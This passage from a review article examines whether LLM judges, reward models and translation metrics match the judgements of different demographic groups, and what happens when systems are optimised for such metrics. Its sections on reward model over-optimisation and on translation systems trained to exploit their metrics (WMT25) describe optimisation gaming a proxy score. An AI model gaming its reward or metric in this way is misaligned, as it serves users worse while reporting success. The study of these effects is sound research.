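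Their second check counts how often a model's most probable answer is also the group's most common one. The racial gaps for instruct models persisted, but this check is less convincing because the most common of six ratings is easier to predict than a single rating. If 60% of people in every group choose the judge's answer and the rest choose one other answer, the judge matches 60% of single annotators but matches the most common answer in 82% of panels of six, counting ties as matches.

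### Naming a group in the prompt

A developer might try to correct an LLM judge by describing an annotator in the prompt, for example as a White person aged 35 to 39. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how much such profiles changed the similarity between a model's judgements and those of the group described. The profiles increased similarity for 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruct models, they increased it for five, made no difference to two and reduced it for five.

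The average for instruct models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles moved these judges towards the ratings of White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high-school education, and away from those of Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss among single traits was for Black annotators, at −0.033 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to −0.020).

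Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. The description fits race better than the other traits, since about half of the POPQUORN participants were women. The losses were mostly on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. No minority profile reduced similarity on politeness.

A group's profile should shift a judge's average rating by as much as the group's own average differs from that of all annotators. The table compares the shift with this difference for instruct models, using published figures converted to points on the five-point scale.

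| Task | Profile | Group's actual difference | Change in the judges' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness | woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Offensiveness | man | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness | White | 0.00 | +0.20 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles evoke stereotypes of how groups react. The best evidence is the result for women. Their offensiveness ratings hardly differed from the overall average, but giving the judges a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.16 points.

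Stereotyping may explain only part of the loss in similarity for Black annotators. The judges moved in the right direction but about 50% too far, and even an accurate shift can lower the similarity if a judge was already too harsh. Suppose all annotators average 2.0, Black annotators average 2.2 and the judge gives 2.5, so its error for Black annotators is 0.3. If the profile adds exactly the true difference of 0.2, the judge gives 2.7 and its error grows to 0.5. The instruct judges probably were too harsh, since the more a profile raised their offensiveness ratings, the more similarity they lost (r = −0.93). In that case, an accurate shift of 0.21 points could by itself account for about 0.05 of the 0.074 loss. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses the profile to estimate Black annotators' ratings gets a worse estimate.

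The judges initially rated politeness too low, at about 2.5 compared with a human average of 3.3, so profiles that raised their ratings usually helped. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction of the group's actual difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting a general error, which a developer could have done without mentioning any group.

When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mock interview in which the model states its own age, race or other traits, the average effect for instruct models was negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators and men. The losses for Black annotators occurred with both wordings, but the gains for majority groups appeared only with the original one. Larger instruct models matched people better overall (r = 0.85 with the logarithm of the number of parameters), but model size had almost no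 relationship with how much profiles helped (r = 0.02 across all 23 models).

### Other audits of LLM judges

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of the same POPQUORN comments and emails. It asked nine models, including GPT-4, for a single rating of each text and measured the absolute difference between that rating and each group's average. On politeness, all nine models were significantly closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. On offensiveness, most models were too, but Tulu2-7B was slightly closer to Black annotators, and several other differences were not significant. Five models were slightly closer to women than to men on politeness, by at most 0.07 points.

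This measure is more sensitive than EMD to the number of annotators. Suppose half the people in every group rate a text 2, half rate it 4, and the judge answers 3. A single annotator's rating is always one point from the judge's, but the mean of six annotators' ratings is 0.31 points away on average. The judge would seem 0.69 points closer to a group with six annotators than to a group with one, which is more than twice the largest racial gap in the study (0.32 points, for GPT-3.5 on offensiveness). With EMD, the judge would be one step away from both groups. So the published gaps could arise even if Black and White annotators had the same opinions.

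Sun and colleagues also found that naming a group in the prompt had inconsistent effects. With GPT-4, it increased the politeness error for Black annotators by 0.13 points and reduced the error for Asian annotators by 0.11. GPT-3.5 appeared to improve on offensiveness when asked how a Black person would rate a comment, but it gave no valid answer for 71% of the comments, so the improvement applies only to the other 29%.

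*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. The models' ratings correlated less with those of Black annotators than with those of White annotators, the only racial or gender gap that was consistent across all five datasets. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 with Black annotators and 0.67 with White annotators. However, using the reliabilities estimated earlier (0.29 for one annotator and 0.71 for six), the extra noise from having one annotator instead of six would by itself reduce 0.67 to about 0.43, so this part of the evidence is also weak.

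Demographic traits were also weak predictors of whether a model would give the same rating as an individual annotator. A statistical model based on gender and race had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where pseudo-R² is a rough counterpart of the share of variation explained. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's strictness and the annotator's agreement with their own group raised it to 0.213. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the added factors, because Alipour and colleagues calculated them from the same ratings they were trying to explain.

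### Judgements of what is reasonable

Many legal rules require "reasonable" behaviour without giving a number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times.

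To compare groups across all the questions, Patel and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale and treated each set of 25 answers as a list of numbers. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, the measure of direction that SemDist also uses for embeddings. The table shows the average similarity between models and people.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Effect size (standard deviations) |
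|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-White | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.22 |
| men and women | 0.702 | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| 45 or older and younger | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| at least a bachelor's degree and less education | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.25 |

All four differences are small, and they are less certain than their published significance levels suggest, because the tests used simulated sets of answers drawn repeatedly from the same few hundred people. The published figures imply about 10,000 draws per group. More draws would make any remaining difference more significant without adding respondents. When Patel and colleagues compared the people's own answers, demographic groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

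The models sometimes differed much more from people in general. When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave 90. No demographic comparison was significant on this question, so the mismatch probably affects every group. The models' answers also varied less than people's on many questions. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

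The audits agree most about race, as the table shows.

| Trait | Text ratings, 12 instruct models | Text ratings, nine models | Legal questions, 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | closer to White people | usually closer to White people | closer to White people |
| Education | college-educated overall, but usually not on offensiveness | not tested | more educated people |
| Gender | no clear difference | slightly closer to women on politeness | slightly closer to men |
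| Age | usually closest to the youngest | not tested | closer to people aged 45 or older |

Both audits of text ratings use POPQUORN, so they are not independent. The legal study used different people and a different task, so its agreement on race is stronger evidence than another analysis of POPQUORN would be. The direction of the racial gap is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is not. None of these audits supports a general claim that LLM judges favour men or women.

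### Reward models and opinion surveys

Reward models can also favour some groups, though not necessarily the ones LLM judges favour. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities, then again used earth mover's distance to compare them with each group's answers. The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, the opposite of the educational pattern in most of the judge audits.

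Opinions about politics and personal life may differ from judgements about a text. The method could also contribute, because a reward model that gives all the answers similar scores has nearly equal probabilities and will seem closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The seven models' rankings of educational groups were inconsistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.42, so the result may not apply to other reward models. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the models closer to that group.

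A model can do well on a standard benchmark and still have such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading open reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but gave higher scores to gender and occupational ones. A model's benchmark rank did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

### Reward models and African American Language

An audit can change the dialect of the text instead of comparing groups of raters. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME). AAL is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and WME is the paper's term for what is often called standard English.

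They started with 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Software converted all three texts to AAL by changing grammar and then spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues then ran three tests:

| Test | What the reward model scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
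| Accuracy | the preferred and rejected replies, with everything in one dialect | about 4 percentage points less accurate in AAL on average, significant for 12 models |
| Dialect preference | the same reply in each dialect | all 17 models scored WME higher, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Steering | an AAL prompt followed by the same reply in each dialect | all 17 models scored the WME reply higher, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85 |

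In the accuracy test, a reward model is correct if it scores the preferred reply higher. The average error rate rose from about 22% in White Mainstream English (WME) to 26% in African American Language (AAL). For example, one model correctly scored a refusal above the reply "1234" when the question about the PIN was in WME, but scored "1234" higher when the question and both replies were in AAL.

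In the third test, the reward models favoured WME replies whichever dialect the prompt was in. Training a chatbot with such a reward model may therefore teach it to answer AAL speakers in WME.

Those speakers may not object. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suitable for its role than one that used standard English. The accuracy result is easier to interpret as a harm, because few users want a less reliable answer to a question written in their own dialect.

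The conversion software is the main weakness of all three tests. AAL speakers had judged its grammar rules to be at least 91% accurate, but linguistics students who spoke AAL rated the naturalness of its spelling changes at 3.01 out of 5. Some converted replies contain forms such as "uploat" and "infermation", which look more like typing errors than dialect. A dialect classifier gave the preferred replies an average AAL score of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after it, compared with 0.39 for AAL texts written by people. The reward models may have penalised odd spelling as well as AAL. Adding a similar number of misspellings to the WME replies, without changing their grammar, would help to separate the two effects.

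Mire and colleagues also repeated the dialect-preference test on 2,365 AAL texts written or spoken by people, each paired with a human translation into WME. Six models scored WME significantly higher, nine scored AAL significantly higher and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were social media posts, which the researchers had to score without a prompt, so they differ from the replies that reward models usually assess. Even so, the mixed results make the evidence for a general bias against naturally written AAL much weaker than the evidence for a bias against the converted texts.

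The accuracy test does not measure agreement with AAL speakers either, because it relies on the assumption that the preferred reply in WME would remain the preferred reply in AAL. Some RewardBench preferences are not human judgements at all, but rest on the assumption that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker one's. To measure whether reward models match AAL speakers' preferences, researchers would need to ask those speakers to choose between replies.

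### Annotators, pretraining and instruction tuning

A mismatch with one group's judgements may arise because the annotators came mainly from another group, or it may come from pretraining or instruction tuning. To identify one of these causes, researchers have to vary it while keeping the others constant.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on one of two underlying models, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across many prompts, Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

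The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before any instruction tuning, and in new reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from both with identical preference data and settings. The annotators therefore cannot be the cause. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design. It also does not show that pretraining causes the racial gap in the judge audits, because it compared values expressed in single words, not ratings by demographic groups.

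Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 of their instruct models alongside the matching base models, which provides evidence about instruction tuning. Profiles helped base-model judges with every group, but moved instruct models' judgements away from those of several groups. Something after pretraining probably causes this harm. But developers often train instruct models on human preferences as well as on examples of good answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tuning method from the effect of who supplied the data.

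Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models may do worse on African American Language (AAL) because their training data contains little of it. The public preference datasets they examined had average AAL scores of only 0.05 to 0.08. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a reward model on more AAL. Models might also have learned to treat AAL differently during pretraining, and annotators might have rated AAL replies lower.

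None of these audits varies the annotators while keeping the model and texts constant. The earlier study that trained toxicity classifiers separately on men's and women's ratings used this kind of design. An equivalent test for reward models would train copies of one base model on the same replies, each with a different group's preferences, and then compare every copy with new annotators from all the groups. Such tests are difficult with existing data because developers publish little about who supplied their preference ratings. Without such a test, the finding that a judge is closest to White annotators does not show that White annotators supplied its training data, or that recruiting different annotators would remove the gap.

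## What happens when systems are optimised for the metric

Optimising for a metric changes which outputs users receive, whereas an audit only scores existing outputs. A small measurement error can therefore make the system worse. Developers can generate several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, filter training data with the metric, or use its score as a reward during training. Each method favours good outputs, but also outputs that the metric overrates.

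### How selection enlarges a small gap

In an invented example, a metric reproduces group 1's ratings exactly. Group 2 agrees with group 1 on 98% of a system's outputs but strongly dislikes the other 2%.

| Type of output | Share of outputs | Metric and group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| Good | 18% | 80 | 80 |
| Divisive | 2% | 90 | 30 |

Suppose a developer generates n outputs for each input and keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer will keep a divisive output if at least one of the n is divisive, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and a plain output only if all n are plain, which has probability 0.8ⁿ.

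| n | Chance that a divisive output wins | Average rating, group 1 | Average rating, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 64.2 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 8% | 72.6 | 67.9 |
| 10 | 18% | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| 50 | 64% | 86.4 | 48.2 |
| 100 | 87% | 88.7 | 36.6 |

The difference between the groups grows from 1.2 points to 52. Group 2 benefits from mild selection, so a developer who tested only n = 4 would see no harm. An ordinary validation study would not reveal it either. When two randomly chosen outputs have different metric scores, group 2 prefers the higher-scoring one in 88% of cases, because divisive outputs are rare until selection makes them common.

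Selecting the output with the highest score can also benefit both groups. Suppose instead that the metric's scores and group 2's ratings both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that their correlation is r. Selection then raises group 2's average rating by r times as much as it raises the score. The best of 100 outputs scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so if r is 0.8, group 1 gains 2.5 standard deviations and group 2 gains 2.0. Group 2 gains less than group 1 but is still better off than before. This result depends on the groups still agreeing about the outputs with the very highest scores, and a typical validation sample contains few of those.

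### Over-optimisation of reward models

Experiments on reward models have found a similar rise and fall, caused by errors in the reward model rather than by disagreement between groups. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised language models for the scores these reward models gave. The score from the gold-standard model rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning.

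Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the tuned model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the earlier law for the gold score as

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. The 2024 paper found that the same formula also fits methods that tune a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so the result does not show directly what people would prefer.

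Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model to supply the answers. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings little real gain and risks a decline. The logarithm grows so slowly that, ignoring constants, 3,000 comparisons would support about 80% of the gain that 300,000 would. If people's judgements behave the same way, a few thousand comparisons from the right group could be worth more than a very large number from the wrong one.

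These experiments cannot test that possibility because each has a single standard of quality, so no groups disagree. They show how optimisation affects the fitting error but not how it affects the population gap.

### Translation systems that exploit their metrics

Machine translation researchers have compared optimised outputs with human ratings. Many of these studies use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a form of best-of-n selection. The system generates many candidate translations, uses a metric to score each one against all the others, and keeps the one with the highest average score. A simpler version keeps the candidate with the best score on a metric that needs no reference translation.

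Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied both methods to 128 candidates per text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. Selecting by MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score from XCOMET-XXL, another trained metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the score from chrF, a fixed formula, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

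Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse. Two of those cases used metrics adapted to the language, a version of AfriCOMET for Swahili and IndicCOMET for Malayalam, so such adaptation evidently does not make a metric safe to optimise.

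In one Chinese example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet and will go out in the afternoon. Selection by MetricX produced a fluent English version in which the seller does not have the item in stock, and XCOMET-XXL also gave that version the better score. For most language pairs, selecting by a single metric made translations less accurate. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations, but Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this was mainly because they were more fluent, and newer language models are already fluent. Only one person rated each translation, so the findings may partly reflect individual raters' standards.

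Choosing the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics worked better. Human raters scored the best such combination significantly higher than greedy decoding. Combining metrics probably helps because a flawed candidate has to score well on several of them to be chosen. This protects against the quirks of one metric, but not against a preference that all the metrics learned from the same kind of annotator.

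Checking an optimised system with a different metric has the same weakness. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it "metric interference" when developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or related ones. In their English–Chinese test, selecting among 20 candidates by COMET-22 raised that score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Without interference, a COMET gain that large would normally mean people preferred the new system more than 90% of the time. Selecting by BLEURT, a related metric, also distorted the COMET scores of individual translations, though less strongly.

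Interference was milder when metrics were used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 examples picked from 10 million. Three metrics each gave the highest score to the model trained on data selected with that same metric, but most metrics scored models trained on filtered data above one trained on a random sample. Metric-based filtering therefore probably helped, although the scores could not show which filter was best.

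Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, which uses other metrics to estimate what the interfering metric's score should have been. For most language pairs in WMT's 2024 data, it ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did. MintAdjust does not improve the translations themselves, and because it learns only from metrics, it cannot correct an error that all the metrics share.

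### A metric-trained system at WMT

WMT's 2025 competition shows interference on a larger scale. When Kocmi and colleagues released the preliminary automatic ranking, they warned that some developers had optimised their entries for the metrics used to produce it. Combining several metrics only partly reduced the problem, because trained metrics tend to give similar scores.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, had ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to judge translations. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET model and GEMBA with two other LLMs. The table shows human scores out of 100 for some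 of the pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | System with the highest human score |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

People still rated the system trained on metrics best in ten language pairs, among the entries that used only public data and at most 20 billion parameters. But the automatic ranking did not show how much its quality varied between languages. An Icelandic reader who relied on that ranking would have chosen a system 14 points below the best one.

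The Egyptian Arabic result matters most for fairness. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics often have no information about which language or dialect the user requested. CometKiwi, one such metric, scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Command A (0.658 against 0.533), although their human scores were 3.2 and 74.0. GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, ranked them correctly, at 75.0 and 80.0. Across the 18 systems that people rated, the rank correlation between the automatic and human rankings is about −0.27, calculated from the published results.

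The result shows that the ranking metrics did not penalise use of the wrong variety, so a developer who optimised for them would have had little incentive to fix it. It does not prove that optimisation caused the error, since some systems with no known metric-based training, such as Aya Expanse 8B, also scored close to zero. Only three annotators rated the Arabic translations, though they agreed closely.

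### Unequal gains from tuning chatbots

The translation studies compare metrics with the judgements of people in general. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, asked instead which users benefit when developers turn a language model into a chatbot. Developers normally first train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then optimise it for the preferences of people or another model (preference tuning).

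The first test gave nine models transcripts of conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. One speaker described a secret word, and the model had to guess it. Before tuning, the models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral 7B gained from supervised fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
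|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

All three groups gained, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 to 17.1 percentage points. The small initial gap is weak evidence that the original models served the dialects equally well, because they almost always failed, which left little room for a gap. Fine-tuning may have revealed a difference the models had already acquired in pretraining.

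Preference tuning had much smaller effects. It significantly improved accuracy on American English in one model, Zephyr, and had no significant effect in another, Starling. Most of the measured gap therefore arose before preference tuning. GPT-4 rather than human annotators supplied the preferences for three of the four chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of choosing a narrow group of people to supply them.

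The results for languages also point to the example answers. Reading comprehension did not become significantly worse in any of nine languages, even though the developers mainly targeted English. One dataset used for the chatbot Tülu 2 was 13.1% non-English, which probably explains that model's gains. The dataset contained only 71 Bengali examples, and the model got worse in Bengali on a second task, finding answers in a passage.

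On opinion surveys, tuning moved the models' answers closer to those of Americans, relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Before tuning, for example, Llama 2's answers matched Nigerians' more than Americans' by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version's answers were closer to Americans' than to Nigerians', by 3.5 points.

A biased reward model does not always produce a similarly biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues tested Starling's reward model on 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the chatbot trained with this reward model did not show the same ranking and stayed close to the original Mistral model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during tuning, so the reward model's bias had no chance to affect the chatbot.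 If so, a reward model's bias is most likely to matter on the kinds of prompts that developers use in training.

The models date from 2023, and developers have since changed their data and methods, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

### Classifiers trained on different groups

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers on the fairness judgements of different groups of annotators. They showed Americans pairs of often toxic comments that differed in the group mentioned, for example women instead of Catholics, and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

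| Annotators used for training | Tested on | Same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White, then non-White | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Non-White | non-White, then White | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | under 38, then 38 and over | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| 38 and over | 38 and over, then under 38 | 59.1% | 55.0% |

Classifiers sometimes predicted a group's answers better when they were trained on annotators from a different group. The classifier trained on White annotators predicted non-White annotators' answers better than the one trained on non-White annotators (58.4% compared with 55.6%), and the classifier trained on younger annotators predicted older people's answers better than the one trained on older annotators. The amount of data and the consistency of the answers may have mattered more than who gave them. Choosing annotators from the right group does not help much if the resulting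 metric is too inaccurate to capture their views.

Lerner and colleagues also combined the groups' classifiers in an ensemble, giving each one an equal vote. They compared it with a single classifier trained on all the answers, in which groups with more answers had more influence. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for eight of nine broad groups. It was also significantly more accurate for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and not significantly worse for the other 15.

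However, the accuracy gaps between groups widened. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White annotators and from 63.0% to 68.4% for White annotators, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points. The gap between younger and older annotators almost doubled, from 5.5 to 10.4 points. Part of the improvement may come from combining several classifiers, which often raises accuracy however the data is divided. A fairer comparison would use an ensemble of the same size trained on randomly chosen annotators.

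The experiment is also limited as evidence about preferences. The older part of the dataset contained few personal opinions, so the classifiers learned what annotators thought the average American would say. Groups might differ more, or in other ways, when giving their own opinions.

### Three kinds of harm

The fairness argument against optimising for a narrow metric holds only if the metric misjudges what some users want, optimisation pushes the system in the direction of that error, and the change harms those users. A gap between populations establishes only the first condition. The evidence needed for the third depends on the type of harm.

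| Harm | Example | What researchers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | captions become harder for hard-of-hearing viewers to follow | the group understands less or rates the output lower than it would with a realistic alternative |
| Misrepresentation | a translator replaces a dialect with the standard language | the output misrepresents the group or its language, and members of the group object to it |
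| Unfair allocation | a college stops paying for human captioners because automatic captions score well | a decision based on the score takes a benefit from some people without a relevant reason |

Mire and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on African American Language and tended to favour replies in mainstream English, and they see the first two harms in these results. But they did not test chatbots trained with these reward models, and the Starling result shows that a chatbot does not necessarily inherit its reward model's bias. To establish that such chatbots serve speakers of African American Language worse, researchers would need to train them and ask those speakers to use them.

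Showing that a metric leads to unfair allocation requires evidence about decisions as well as outputs. A captioning metric could be inaccurate for hard-of-hearing students without affecting what a college provides. But even a small error could deprive many students of a human captioner if it raised the score for automatic captions just above a pass mark.

People also disagree about whether unequal gains are unfair. If tuning improves a chatbot by 36 points for Americans and 20 for Indians, some would argue that nobody has lost anything. Others would reply that developers chose how to spend their effort and might have achieved nearly the same total benefit with a smaller gap. Which argument is stronger depends partly on whether such an alternative was available, so researchers should compare the tuned system with other possible systems as well as with its earlier version.

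### Whether a fitted metric still beats WER for everyone

A speech recognition developer could reply that WER describes no one's judgements well. If a metric fitted to young French volunteers is also better than WER for older readers, optimising for it helps both groups, even if it helps the volunteers more. WER is not neutral either, as the Māori and Malayalam spellings showed.

Under the bell-curve model, optimising for the new metric instead of WER benefits any group whose judgements correlate more strongly with the new metric. Suppose WER correlates at 0.4 with both groups' judgements, while the new metric correlates at 0.8 with group 1's and 0.6 with group 2's. Choosing the best of 100 transcripts by the new metric instead of WER would raise the gain in judged quality from 1.0 to 2.0 standard deviations for group 1 and from 1.0 to 1.5 for group 2. If the new metric's correlation with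 group 2's judgements were only 0.3, group 2 would gain only 0.75 and would be better off with WER.

Existing comparisons give the reply some support. SemDist matched people's choices better than WER did, both among the French readers and in the larger English study. But fitted metrics are not always better. For speech-recognition captions, ACE2 correlated less strongly than WER with the ratings of a mostly deaf and hard-of-hearing audience, and in African languages, COMET-22 did worse than the simple formula chrF. All these studies measured agreement on existing outputs. As the example of divisive outputs shows, a metric can do well on such a test and still harm a group once developers optimise for it.

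A direct test would tune two copies of one speech recogniser with the same data and computing power, one for WER and the other for the fitted metric. Readers from each group would then choose between the two copies' transcripts of new recordings, without knowing which copy produced which. The reply holds for a group if its members choose the transcripts from the copy tuned for the fitted metric significantly more than half the time. Detecting a true preference of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 independent choices per group. If each reader made 20 choices and 5% of the variation came from lasting differences between readers, the test would need about 1,530 choices, or 77 readers, per group.

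A third copy, tuned for a metric fitted to the judgements of the group missing from the original annotators, would show what that group loses when developers rely on other people's judgements. The group might prefer the second copy to the WER copy and still much prefer the third. None of the optimisation experiments described above involved tuning a speech recogniser to one group's perception and measuring the effect on another, so they don't test the warning in the HATS ethics statement.

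## Remedies that have been tested

Developers who suspect that their annotators do not represent their users can reweight existing ratings, add simulated raters, keep each group's results separate or recruit more widely. Tests of these remedies have mostly measured how well they estimate people's judgements, and rarely whether users get better output.

### Reweighting the ratings

Post-stratification is the standard form of reweighting. A developer averages the ratings within each group, then combines the group averages in proportion to each group's share of the users:

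r̂(x) = Σ_g v_g r̄_g(x).

Here r̄_g(x) is the average rating that annotators from group g gave output x, and v_g is the group's share of users. If w_g is its share of annotators, the formula gives each annotator in the group a weight of v_g/w_g.

In the earlier example, group 1 gave an output 80 points, group 2 gave it 50, and 90% of annotators came from group 1, so the pooled mean was 77. If the users are split evenly, post-stratification gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. Each group 1 annotator has a weight of 0.56, and each group 2 annotator has a weight of 5.

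The correction costs precision because the result depends heavily on a few people. If ratings vary equally within both groups, n annotators provide as much information as

n / Σ_g (v_g²/w_g)

annotators recruited in the right proportions. In this example, 1,000 annotators are worth only 360.

The HUMAINE survey of chatbot preferences uses quotas, so that no group's result depends on only a few people, and weights its results by census figures. Because a census counts residents, the weighted ranking estimates what the whole adult population would prefer, which may differ from what current chatbot users prefer.

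If no annotators come from a group, there are no ratings to reweight. A developer can merge the group with a similar one, but this assumes that the two judge alike. Unrecorded traits cause a less visible problem. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that even a sample of simulated survey respondents with exactly the right mix of sex, age and region gives biased estimates if answers within those categories differ from the population's.

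Reweighting can increase the error when a group's annotators are unlike many of its users. Suppose young people make up 90% of annotators and half of users, and all rate a synthetic voice at 60. The older annotators, who are all confident computer users, rate it at 70. Half of the older users agree with them, but the other half rate it at 40, so the true average across all users is 57.5. The annotators' unweighted mean is 61. Giving the older annotators half the weight, to match the older share of users, raises the mean to 65.

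### An estimator with two chances to be right

Guerdan and colleagues combine reweighting with a model that predicts human ratings. Among its inputs are persona ratings, which come from an LLM prompted to judge as a person with particular traits. Their estimate of a system's average rating is

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ_i μ̂_i + (1/N_s) Σ_j α̂_j (Y_j − μ̂_j).

The first term averages the predicted ratings, μ̂, over N_t combinations of raters and outputs from the target population. The second term uses N_s combinations from the annotators to measure how far each real rating, Y, differs from its prediction, and weights the difference by α̂ to match the target population. The weight also accounts for raters who drop out. If a type of rater is twice as common among users as among annotators but finishes the task only half the time, each completed rating from that type gets a weight of 4.

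The estimator is "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the weights are right. The table continues the two-group example, in which the true average among users is 65. The wrong predictions are 75 for group 1 and 70 for group 2, and the wrong weights are 1 for everyone.

| Predictions | Weights | First term | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 72.5 | −7.5 | 65 |
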